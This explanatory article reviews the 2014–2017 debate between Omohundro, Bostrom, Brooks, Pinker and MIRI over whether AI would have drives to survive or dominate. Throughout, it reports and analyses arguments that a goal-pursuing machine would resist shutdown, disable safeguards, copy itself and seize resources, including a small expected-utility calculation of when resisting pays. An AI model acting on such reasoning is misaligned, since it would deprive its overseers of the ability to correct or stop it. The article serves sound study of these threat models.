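# Machine learning researchers' claims, 2014–2017, that AI would have no drive to survive or dominate

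## The claim about evolved drives and the argument it was meant to answer

Between 2014 and 2017, several well-known researchers told the public that it need not fear a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI). Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the wish to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that AI systems have no intentions at all. The warnings at the time came partly from films and newspapers, and partly from a small technical and philosophical literature, much of it by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This literature was about what a capable machine would do in pursuit of whatever goal its makers gave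 it, a question that a good answer to the films can leave unaddressed.

LeCun claimed that a chess-playing machine has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, since its ancestors did not have to escape predators and it has no offspring to protect. Omohundro had been arguing since 2007 that nobody needs to build the instinct in. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

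Both statements can be true, because they concern different kinds of motive. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, such as winning at chess. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means to a final goal, as a chess player might want a good night's sleep before a match. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal philosopher John Danaher described final goals as an agent's reason for being, around which it organizes everything else it does. An evolved drive is a motive that natural selection built into an animal, such as fear of death or the wish for rank. In animals, survival works much like a final goal, since a rabbit runs from a fox to stay alive and not to achieve something else.

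Engineers usually speak of an objective function rather than goals in this sense. An objective function is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize, such as the expected result of the game for a chess program or the number of misfiled messages for a spam filter. Neither quantity includes a term for the program's own survival. LeCun argues that the term stays absent until an engineer adds it. Omohundro argues that a system without this term can still have reason to protect itself, because it may need to keep running to maximize or minimize the quantity it was given.

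### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Omohundro (2008) opened the paper by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that, without special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. He argued that this behavior comes from pursuing a goal at all, even if no programmer intends it.

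Omohundro had ten minutes to present the case at the conference, and he published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Its passages on self-protection together make the following argument.

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. This is Omohundro's definition of the word "intelligent", and he does not mind whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.
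2. The system has at least some ability to predict what its actions will lead to.
3. If someone turns the chess robot off or destroys it, it plays no more chess.
4. By the robot's own measure, then, an action that allows the shutdown leads to a very poor outcome.
5. The robot therefore acts to prevent the shutdown.

The measure in the fourth step is what economists call a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent weighs each outcome of an action by its probability and picks the action with the highest average, its expected utility. A calculation much simpler than any a real machine would face shows how survival enters. Suppose the robot would win *w* more games if it stayed on, an attempt to block the shutdown would succeed with probability *q*, and the attempt would set it back by the equivalent of *c* games. Complying brings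 no further wins, while resisting brings *qw* − *c* on average, so resisting is the better choice whenever *qw* is larger than *c*. The calculation includes no fear of death, and survival matters only as the condition for winning the *w* games.

Omohundro applied the same reasoning to resources. Nearly every goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and he expected a machine with more of them to do better at almost anything. The chess robot could play better with more processors, and its goal includes no rule against taking other people's.

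Omohundro made this short argument within a longer one, which drew much of the criticism. A system that can rewrite its own code has a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm will benefit it for the rest of its future. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money driving in circles without ever being better off. According to a theorem in economics, agents avoid such losses only if they behave as though they were maximising expected utility. Omohundro concluded that self-improving machines of every design will come to behave this way and will then protect their utility functions from change.

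A machine needs only a goal and a rough forecast to get from the first step of the chess robot argument to the fifth. One can therefore accept the argument while doubting that real systems will ever become perfectly consistent maximisers, which the theorem does not show. Doubts about the economic model of the mind weaken Omohundro's claim to cover AI systems "of any design" far more than they weaken his claim about a machine that plainly has a goal and plans for it.

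The abstract that Omohundro (2007) posted with *The Basic AI Drives* defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro therefore expects that an engineer would have to remove or outweigh a motive for survival, whereas LeCun expects that an engineer would have to add one.

Omohundro proposed some countermeasures to such drives in an article for the Australian magazine *Issues*, which he put on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. Designers could make a system place a high value on shutting itself down gracefully in specified circumstances and a low value on any resources outside a fixed pool. They could also have it seek human approval before it changes itself. He was less hopeful about patches for single bad behaviours. The chess robot might find that money buys chess books and begin to rob people at cash machines. If its designers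 gave it a revulsion against standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people from just beyond ten feet or hire somebody else to do it.

Omohundro allowed exceptions too. A system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on, though he called such goals "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) also described exceptions to goal protection, in which machines accept a change to their goals because the alternative is worse. A defeated military system might let its conqueror rewrite some of its goals if it could keep the rest and escape destruction. This fits his general view that a machine protects itself for the sake of its goals, and can give up part of itself or some of its goals to save the rest.

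### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave a more guarded version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He began by warning against reading human motives into machines, using an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI. Old science-fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to women. Bostrom thought that even such an alien would be more like us than an AI need be. The alien evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury, predators and its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

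Two years before the public dispute began, Bostrom published the same evolutionary premise that LeCun and Pinker relied on and made it the starting point of his case for concern.

Bostrom drew from this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He aimed the thesis at people who hope that a machine would become wise or kind as it became very intelligent. He granted that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, but replied that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. His claim concerns what is logically possible, and he added that it might be hard in practice to give a machine any particular goal. He also noted some marginal limits, such as that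 a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

LeCun and Pinker had little reason to disagree with any of this, because their claim that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate applies the orthogonality thesis to one case. Their dispute with Bostrom must be over his other thesis, instrumental convergence.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. Bostrom wrote that attaining them would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could act later to make success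 more likely, provided it still existed. It therefore has a reason now to ensure its survival. Bostrom added that humans seem to value their survival for its own sake as well. Designers could make artificial agents that don't, but over a fairly wide range of conditions, he argued, those agents would still care about their survival "instrumentally to some degree".

Anyone who replies that machines lack a survival instinct is repeating half of that passage without addressing the half that needs an answer.

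Bostrom spent much of the paper qualifying his thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. He thought that keeping one's goals is more basic than staying alive. Software can copy itself or move to another computer, so a software agent may care little about any particular body or installation, provided that something with its goals carries on. Whether an agent has reason to gather resources also depends on its circumstances. It may not find the effort worthwhile if it lacks technology that makes it easy, or if rivals have already taken what there is. The thesis also can't be used to predict particular actions, since a very intelligent agent may find ways to reach the same instrumental goals that no human would think of.

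Bostrom also argued, however, that a modest final goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend further resources on repeatedly checking the count, as long as it had no better use for them. Another of his examples is a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without humans, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not changed.

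The machine in that story never wishes anybody harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, kept this feature. A page of its online companion, *Instrumental Convergence*, describes the issue as "not malice, but indifference". It compares instrumental goals to petrol stations, since nearly all drivers have to refuel, whatever their destination.

Most readers met the argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Its seventh chapter has the same title as the 2012 paper and again discusses self-preservation and the keeping of goals under instrumental convergence. Danaher summarised the chapter that July for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. In his version, anything likely to help an agent reach its final goals, whatever they are and across a wide range of environments,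 is likely to be a sub-goal "of all agents". The 2012 thesis was about "many" agents. A single exception would count against Danaher's stronger claim but not against Bostrom's, so it matters a good deal which wording a critic had read.

### What the argument assumes

The chess robot and pi calculator examples rest on four assumptions, and the small calculation about the robot helps show the role each one plays.

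The goal has to concern the future. A program whose whole task is to name the best move in the present position gains nothing from existing afterward, so *w* is zero. Even some long-range goals don't depend on the survival of whoever pursues them. A fish can release thousands of eggs and swim away, because the eggs need no further attention from it. A chess robot whose only goal is that games are won, by whichever machine, loses nothing if a stronger robot replaces it. Bostrom's phrase "many scenarios" allows for such cases. Neither he nor Omohundro worked out how common they would be among the goals that people actually give to machines.

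The machine also needs a model of the world that includes its own shutdown. Ordinary chess programs lack one because they search only through positions on a board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) builds a philosophical objection on this. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space for which its designers defined it, so it makes no sense to think that more computing power would lead the program to step outside that space. This is right about existing chess programs, and it corrects a misleading impression that Omohundro's choice of example can leave. But Omohundro had stipulated a different machine, a robot that predicts the effects of its actions in the world, and the physical world is part of such a robot's search space. The objection denies that chess programs satisfy a premise of his argument, but it does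 not show that the conclusion fails to follow for machines that do satisfy it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* later raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

The argument also depends on the machine's ability to act on what the model predicts. A machine with no arms, no network connection and no one to persuade has a *q* close to zero, so it gains almost nothing by resisting. Omohundro expected such barriers to give way as machines improved, since an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve. Bostrom concentrated on superintelligence, which would reason far better than any human, and so largely took the ability for granted. Doubts about whether such machines will arrive soon, or ever, are doubts about this ability. They affect how much anyone should worry now, but not the reasoning about motives.

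Finally, the argument requires that nothing else in the machine's goals outweigh the gain. This is Omohundro's proviso in another form, and in the calculation a competing goal would make *c* large. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its utility function counts games and gives no negative weight to murder. If its goals also included the welfare of the people around it, or obeying an instruction to stop, it might calculate that resistance would win it more games and still comply. Making a machine's goals match what people want is called value alignment. Omohundro and Bostrom both concluded from the argument that designers have to work on value alignment and cannot rely on harmless-looking goals to produce harmless machines.

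None of these assumptions involves evolution, emotion, consciousness or ill will, so the remark that machines did not evolve does not directly challenge any of them. It could become a real objection if someone argued, for instance, that only natural selection produces long-range goals, or that systems made by engineers will always have a goal that favours obedience. But those are claims about how machines get their goals, and they would need their own evidence.

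### The version in the headlines

In 2014, many people had read about Omohundro's paper but few had read it. That April, the American political site Hot Air shared an article about the chess robot under the headline *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). The original article quoted Omohundro's reasoning accurately and at length, including the term "instrumental subgoal", then said that a more logical robot is more likely to "fight you to the death". Other coverage that month mentioned *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which machines wage war on humanity.

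Omohundro's wording partly invited this. In the 2013 text, he wrote that the robot "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection" and compared it to a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess. He meant that the robot's goals include no concern for anyone. But "sociopath" and "paranoid" describe disordered people, and a reader could easily picture a malevolent AI.

Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking then spread the alarm to far more people than any paper on expected utility could have reached. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that AI developers were summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. As newspapers repeated them, these remarks didn't explain why a machine would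 do such a thing, and the word "demon" implied malevolence. Researchers who had met the case for concern mainly in this form could fairly reply that their programs had no malice toward anyone.

Few of the people who were seriously worried defended the film version, in which robots become self-aware and rebel. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies dangerous AI, called it "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. Yet he labelled his survey of the other paths "malevolent AI", so the worried side also used terms loosely. The better argument was still easy to find. The 2012 paper was public, *Superintelligence* was selling well, and in November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated the instrumental point in the same exchange where some of the sceptics were writing.

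Omohundro thought the trouble went beyond the newspapers. In January 2016, he recalled that he had expected audiences to agree that there was an issue and start thinking about safe designs. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no difficulty with the logic, but people stood up in his lectures, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Some critics called the argument anthropomorphic. Others thought it applied only to systems built on logic, or only to emotional ones, or attributed it to an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence. He counted hundreds of hostile posts in online discussions.

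This is the recollection of one party to the dispute, who names none of his critics, so it cannot show how common each objection was or how well the critics argued it. But his list includes the complaint that the argument "only applies to evolved systems", which shows that the evolutionary objection was raised by people who had heard the argument itself, rather than learning about the chess robot from a headline.

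Omohundro's reply to them is weaker than it could have been. He wrote that the drives apply to anything that is trying to accomplish something, citing committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. But bacteria and insects evolved, and evolved creatures staff the committees and companies, so none of the examples shows a system without an evolutionary past protecting itself. In 2016 the case that such systems would have these drives rested on reasoning alone, which Omohundro thought sufficient. He also pointed to a new formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a start on a more rigorous science of goal-driven systems. He answered "Of course not!" to the question of whether people should stop building autonomous systems, and he saw no evidence that giving machines suitable goals would be extremely hard.

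### Three questions for the replies

Because the warning circulated in two versions, a researcher's reassurance may be a sound reply to the one in the headlines but irrelevant to Bostrom's. Three questions help to determine which version a reassurance answers.

1. Does the text state that survival can be a means to a goal? A writer who mentions survival only as an instinct, an emotion or a product of evolution has not yet put the instrumental argument on the table.
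2. Does it deny a premise or the inference? To deny a premise is to hold, for example, that machines will lack long-range goals, or a model of their own shutdown, or that designers will reliably add a goal that outweighs self-protection. To deny the inference is to hold that a machine could meet every condition and still have no reason to stay on.
3. If it does neither, whose argument does it answer? It may be a film, a newspaper, Musk's demon, or a claim that somebody on the worried side really did make.

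The later Human Progress article *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* opens with the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it goes on to name instrumental convergence and reject it as a thesis that relies too heavily on an analogy with living things. That objection does not apply to Bostrom, who set the analogy aside before making his argument. The article's other objection does address the argument, because it denies a premise. It holds that properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control, and so need not develop an ambition to survive. But this depends on the systems being properly designed, and Omohundro's warning was about machines whose designers had not taken that care.

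## Rodney Brooks's 2014 case that AI has no intentions

Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and in 2014 he was chairman of Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) first appeared on Rethink's website, and the robotics site Robohub republished it on 11 November. He told readers to relax about malevolent AI. He thought the fear came from newspaper articles and from prominent people who worked "in tech but not AI", and films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot* had played on it for decades.

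Brooks bases his essay on the claims that existing AI has no volition and that machines with volition are probably centuries away. Unlike LeCun and Pinker, he does not argue from evolution. He uses the word once, in a list of settled science that he contrasts with the barely started science of AI.

### From deep learning to the lizard

Brooks began with deep learning, the method behind most of the progress then in the news. Engineers train a network of many layers on a large set of examples until it gives the right answers. Brooks granted that such programs could tell whether a picture showed a cat, or predict from a rising temperature reading that something in a jet engine was about to fail. But the cat program did not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false. Deep learning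 also did not help to give a machine "intent", or any overarching goals or "wants". Malevolent AI would need all of these abilities and more, he argued, because a machine could not be evil towards people without intending something and understanding human goals, motives and behaviour.

Brooks suggested that the Roomba might have "the most volition and intention" of any robot in the world, since most others worked in completely repetitive settings or had a human operator deciding what they did next. On the days its owner has scheduled, a Roomba starts by itself, finds its way around furniture that somebody has moved and backs away from stairs. When an acoustic sensor detects dirt rattling in the suction system, it circles over the spot until the rattle falls below a threshold. But it treats a person as just another obstacle, and does not know that people have anything to do with the dirt or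 that houses exist. Brooks thought the robot Baxter had a little less intention and a little more awareness of people. If Baxter bumps into somebody, it stops and backs off, but it makes no connection between the person in its way and the person who trained it.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to give AI intentions or an understanding of the world. Connecting a program's symbols to the things they stand for, known as the symbol grounding problem, is an old difficulty. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense in millions of logical sentences, but it had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT got one to land on a branch, and Brooks credited this mostly to better mathematics rather than faster computers. He also doubted that brains are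 computers, and he wanted to see a simulated worm that did everything a worm does before he would believe that a human brain could be simulated within fifty years.

Brooks argued that a volitional AI could succeed at malevolence only if it understood the world directly, had hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and understood humans well enough to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch, and he expected the work to take "most likely, centuries". He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, to show how uncertain the timing was. They had examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and the predictions tended strongly to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years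 ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. He added that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard".

### Whether a planner needs intent

Brooks does not discuss shutdown or acquiring resources, and he mentions neither Omohundro nor Bostrom, so he never raises the instrumental argument. He does, however, deny most of what that argument assumes: that an AI would have long-range goals, foresee being shut down and have the means to act.

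The Roomba is a good test case because Brooks credits it with more intention than any other robot. If somebody switches it off halfway across a room, the rest of the room stays dirty. But the robot has no model of the room an hour from now, or of its own switch, so it cannot compare being on with being off. Giving it a stronger desire to clean, if that means anything, would not make it guard the switch.

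Brooks's case depends largely on what he meant by "intent", but he moved freely between that word and "volition", "wants" and "sentient", which mean very different things. When he describes the Roomba, volition is little more than acting without an operator, which any autonomous planner would do. When he writes of "sentient volitional intelligence", it seems to include feeling, which a planner doesn't need. A route-finding program compares routes on a road map and picks the best without feeling any desire to arrive, and Omohundro's chess robot would do the same with actions in the physical world. Brooks was right that the chess robot would be vastly harder to build than the route-finder, but the added difficulty lies in modelling and searching a much larger world, and an engineer who solved that problem would not then have to add a desire.

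A machine would need some understanding of people to be cruel to them, but it could harm them through indifference without any. A Roomba the size of a bulldozer that could not tell a person from a table leg would be dangerous because of the ignorance that Brooks found reassuring. Baxter is safer to stand next to because its engineers made it stop on contact. However, a machine that had to defeat human efforts to switch it off would need to predict people whether it disliked them or not, so Brooks's list of missing abilities applies to indifferent machines as well as spiteful ones. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter agreed that nobody was likely to create an intentionally evil AI. The commenter noted that Brooks did not directly address machines that don't care about humans, but thought that some of his arguments covered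 them anyway.

Brooks was largely right about the systems of 2014. A cat classifier has an objective function, the number of pictures it gets wrong, but its engineers use this number to adjust the network during training. The finished program labels pictures without pursuing a goal. There was at least one partial exception. In December 2013, the London company DeepMind had combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, and its program learned to play several Atari video games for points. It took future points into account when choosing moves, which is a kind of goal, though one confined to the game.

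### Brooks's other texts, and the evolutionary claim

Brooks returned to the subject in two essays for Edge.org, a website that put a question each year to scientists and other intellectuals. Neither makes the evolutionary argument. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015), he argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general ability of a person who can do the same thing. A program might correctly caption a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could not tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up, and a grotesque collage of baby parts might fool it. He said that fearing conquest because of such programs was like seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive.

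Brooks's other example in the essay was chess. Chess programs on laptops outrank every human player in history, but they don't know they are playing chess and can't tell a student why a move is good, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options. This supports his point about competence, but it also shows that a machine can beat people at something without wanting to win or knowing that it has won.

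Brooks (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complained about news stories of superintelligent systems "waking up and not sharing human ethics". He wrote that the experts behind these stories had jumped so far ahead of the state of the art that they were talking about magic, from which anyone can derive whatever they hope or fear. This is a serious objection to arguments that set no limit on what a machine can do, because nobody can check their conclusions. It applies more strongly to Bostrom's superintelligence than to Omohundro's chess robot, which would have a reason to stay switched on even if it were not superhuman.

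The following year he posted *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), a list of common forecasting mistakes that also ran in *MIT Technology Review*. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes a passage that lists fears of "things that are not going to happen", including AI that has "values different from ours and might try to destroy us". This wording is closer to Bostrom's concern than Brooks's earlier phrase "malevolent AI", because a machine can have different values without malice. In the quoted passage, Brooks again attributes the fear to mistaken predictions and does not mention evolution.

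Brooks also joined the Edge.org discussion of *The Myth of AI* (2014), by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and Pinker made the evolutionary argument in that discussion. MIRI's response, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), quoted the argument from Pinker and did not mention Brooks. The AI researcher Joscha Bach made the same argument in the 2015 collection that included Brooks's essay on competence. In an extract in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Bach wrote that human desires for self-preservation and power come from primate evolution, not from intelligence. The Brooks extract beside it is about image labelling and warp drives.

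Brooks also made this point outside his essays. In a video that The Robot Report quoted, he said that no AI system had the intentionality "even of an insect", and added, "I wish they did". He was describing a failure of his own field after some 55 years of research, which also happened to keep the public safe.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI published its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, in January 2015. Its author praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but thought he barely addressed Bostrom's ideas, and said the public sceptics were confused in three ways.

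The first distinction was between present systems and future ones. The author wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. The worry was about AGI, and news that AGI was fifty years off would hardly make Bostrom lose interest, since his institute at Oxford studied technology on a scale of centuries. This describes Bostrom correctly but is less fair to Brooks. He was answering newspapers that did conflate present and future systems, and he had drawn the same distinction himself when he separated progress in deep learning from building a volitional intelligence.

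MIRI's author also thought Brooks confused how severe a danger is with how soon it will arrive. Brooks had directed his remarks on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, at people who expect that growth to produce AI on schedule, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI around 2029. MIRI's author called Brooks's point about the bird on the branch "entirely correct" but replied that Bostrom did not share Kurzweil's view. In a 2013 survey, the median answers of the most cited AI researchers were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050, that machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these answers put too little weight on later dates.

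According to MIRI, he could still call for work to begin at once, because a safe AGI may take longer to build than an unsafe one. If AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250, the long wait would be little comfort. The argument also assumes that people can do useful work on safety before they know what the machines will be like, and even LessWrong readers disagreed about that. One thought that safety research was "probably mostly premature". Another did not endorse Brooks's call to relax but granted that much of the work had to wait until it was clearer which approaches to AGI were promising.

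The remaining charge, that the sceptics confused automated decisions with ill will, is the most relevant to survival. Brooks had argued that machines would not be malevolent, and he said in his title that they were no threat. The second claim follows from the first only if malevolent machines are the only dangerous ones. MIRI's author countered with the example of a machine without emotions that gets better at planning and scientific prediction, and comes to treat humans as resources or competition because its plans work out better that way. To connect planning to self-protection, the post quotes Stuart Russell's reply to Brooks and others on Edge.org.

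The post's examples show less than that. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million. The software had no malice, so the case shows that a machine can do great harm without intending to. But the software did nothing to keep itself running, and Omohundro's conclusion was about machines that would. MIRI's author also compared AGI to an invasive species, which drives out its rivals without hating them. But invasive species evolved, so this example has the same weakness as Omohundro's bacteria and insect hives.

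The post also responds to the philosopher John Searle, who went further than Brooks. In his review of *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that malice requires real motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers therefore cannot set out to destroy anybody. In his view, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess. Brooks, by contrast, thought machines with volition were possible in time, and his doubts were about how hard they would be to build.

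MIRI's author replied that Bostrom had defined superintelligence without taking any position on consciousness, and asked the reader to imagine being trapped on a life-sized chessboard with Deep Blue steering a robotic knight that could crush people. The prisoner would care which outcomes the machine brought about and how good it was at achieving them, not whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player. This is a good answer to Searle and to the part of Brooks's essay about "wants". It doesn't answer his argument about difficulty, because Brooks thought nobody knew how to build a machine that could steer objects around the real world as well as Deep Blue steers chess pieces.

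### Sotala's objection and the timing claim in 2026

Kaj Sotala, whose report Brooks had cited, commented on the blog post that it was "slightly curious" for Brooks to write that nobody knows when AI will come and then, in the next paragraph, to be very confident that it was too far off to worry about. Sotala thought the report suggested that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be sure either way. MIRI's author quoted the comment and added that a well-informed person in 1850 had good grounds to doubt that anyone would fly in a heavier-than-air machine within sixty years, but no grounds to declare it centuries away.

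Brooks can be partly defended, because he based "centuries" on the bird, the worm and the slow progress of Cyc rather than on the 95 predictions. Those examples are evidence about how hard the problem is. But turning that evidence into a number of years takes an expert's judgment, and the report he relied on had found that experts' dates were no different from anyone else's. The objection therefore counts against his confidence but does not show that he was wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which the same two researchers wrote with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, examined five famous predictions, including Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Anybody who followed up the research that Brooks cited would soon have come across the instrumental argument.

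Brooks's thirty-year forecast runs until 2044, and his prediction of "centuries" extends beyond the lifetime of anyone who read it in 2014. The forecast is also hard to assess because he did not explain how to recognise the intentionality of a lizard in a machine. Language models in 2026 can draft contracts but cannot catch flies, so their abilities are hard to compare with a lizard's.

Parts of Brooks's 2014 essay are now out of date. He wrote that deep learning did not help a machine to explain how it knows something, or to reason about what would follow if it were false. Language models, which are deep-learning systems, now do both in ordinary conversation, if unreliably. Companies also sell AI agents built on these models, which take a task in plain words, break it into steps and carry them out on a computer. People can dispute whether such an agent "wants" anything, but it does plan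 towards a goal, and engineers needed about a decade to build one that could. Brooks was right that more computation would not be enough by itself, since new network designs and training methods also mattered, but computation contributed far more than his essay suggested. Dexterous hands have come more slowly, but his wording also allowed for "other tools", and an agent with a network connection has some.

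Brooks later made his expectations easier to check by publishing *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018, and he has regularly published scorecards of his results since. He wrote there that a common thread was that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to come into use after its first demonstration. In January 2025 the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted a list of upheavals that Brooks thought the world was "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists, or of car and truck drivers worldwide. People still do all of these jobs in October 2026, so he has done well on this kind of question.

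Brooks's success in predicting slow adoption adds little support to his 2014 claim about machine intentions. A planning system with a reason to avoid shutdown would have that reason as soon as it worked in the laboratory, even if every truck still had a human driver.

Brooks's advice to relax about the next few hundred years is hard to square with one of his own favourite maxims. Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, held that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks had quoted this in "The Seven Deadly Sins", and his August 2018 interview with Russ Roberts for Econlib, *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), started with it. His record on drivers and coders does fit Amara's view of the short run.

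## The November 2014 exchange on Edge.org about natural selection and goals

Brooks was one of eighteen people who commented on Lanier's "The Myth of AI" after Edge.org published it on 14 November 2014. Lanier had been reading news reports of Musk's and Hawking's warnings and talked about them for an hour while visiting John Brockman, the site's editor. In his introduction to the transcript, Brockman named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of the reason the subject was back in the news. He asked for comments of up to 500 words, which did not have to be about the piece. Nobody had asked the commenters to answer Bostrom, and the American edition of his book had been out for only about two months.

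Lanier's own complaint was mainly economic. Automatic translation needs fresh examples every day from millions of human translators, and he thought they went unpaid because the myth of AI made the software look as if it worked alone. On takeover, he asked readers to imagine cheap 3-D-printed drones that kill people, and argued that it hardly matters whether terrorists, teenagers or an AI program sends them out, because the danger comes from the drone. In a footnote to its response, MIRI compared this to crediting humanity's rule over the planet to our limbs rather than our intelligence. It would also matter whether the program plans, because if the police began seizing printers, a program that released drones at random would carry on as before, while one pursuing a goal might take the police into account.

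### Pinker's argument

Pinker is a cognitive psychologist best known for his books on language and the mind, and has never worked as an AI researcher. But his comment is one of the clearest statements of the evolutionary argument. In the passage MIRI quoted, he reasons as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. The goal is not part of the intelligence: "being smart is not the same as wanting something."
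3. History has produced some megalomaniacal despots and psychopathic killers, but they result from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.
4. The wish to dominate is therefore not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems, and even a superhumanly intelligent robot need not want to depose its masters or take over the world.

Pinker thought that people who expect otherwise are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

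The third premise is narrower than it needs to be, since hens and wolves, which also evolved, compete for rank too. The conclusion follows from the premises as long as it is about an evolved drive to dominate. But readers who want to know whether they are safe need the stronger conclusion that such a machine would have no reason at all to take power. To reach it, Pinker would have to add the premise that creatures seek power only when they have inherited a wish for it, and he does not argue for this.

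Two months later, Pinker (2015) gave a longer version of his argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, part of the same Edge.org collection as Brooks's essay on competence. He predicted that roboticists would build in safeguards as they went along, with the same common sense that went into food processors and table saws. He doubted that an intelligent machine would deliberately disable the safeguards, asking rhetorically, "Why would it want to?" Omohundro had already answered that question. A safeguard that blocks an action also blocks whatever the machine would have gained from it, so the machine may have a reason to remove the safeguard even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

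In the essay, Pinker also comes close to the instrumental argument when he describes a machine that pursues one of its goals so effectively that it does so at the expense of the others. His example is "commandeering energy", which he treats as a goal that people have programmed into the machine. Omohundro claimed that nobody would need to program it in, because the machine would seek energy to achieve its other goals. Pinker responds to the worry about such a machine by arguing that AI progresses slowly, so engineers have plenty of time to test each version and fix problems.

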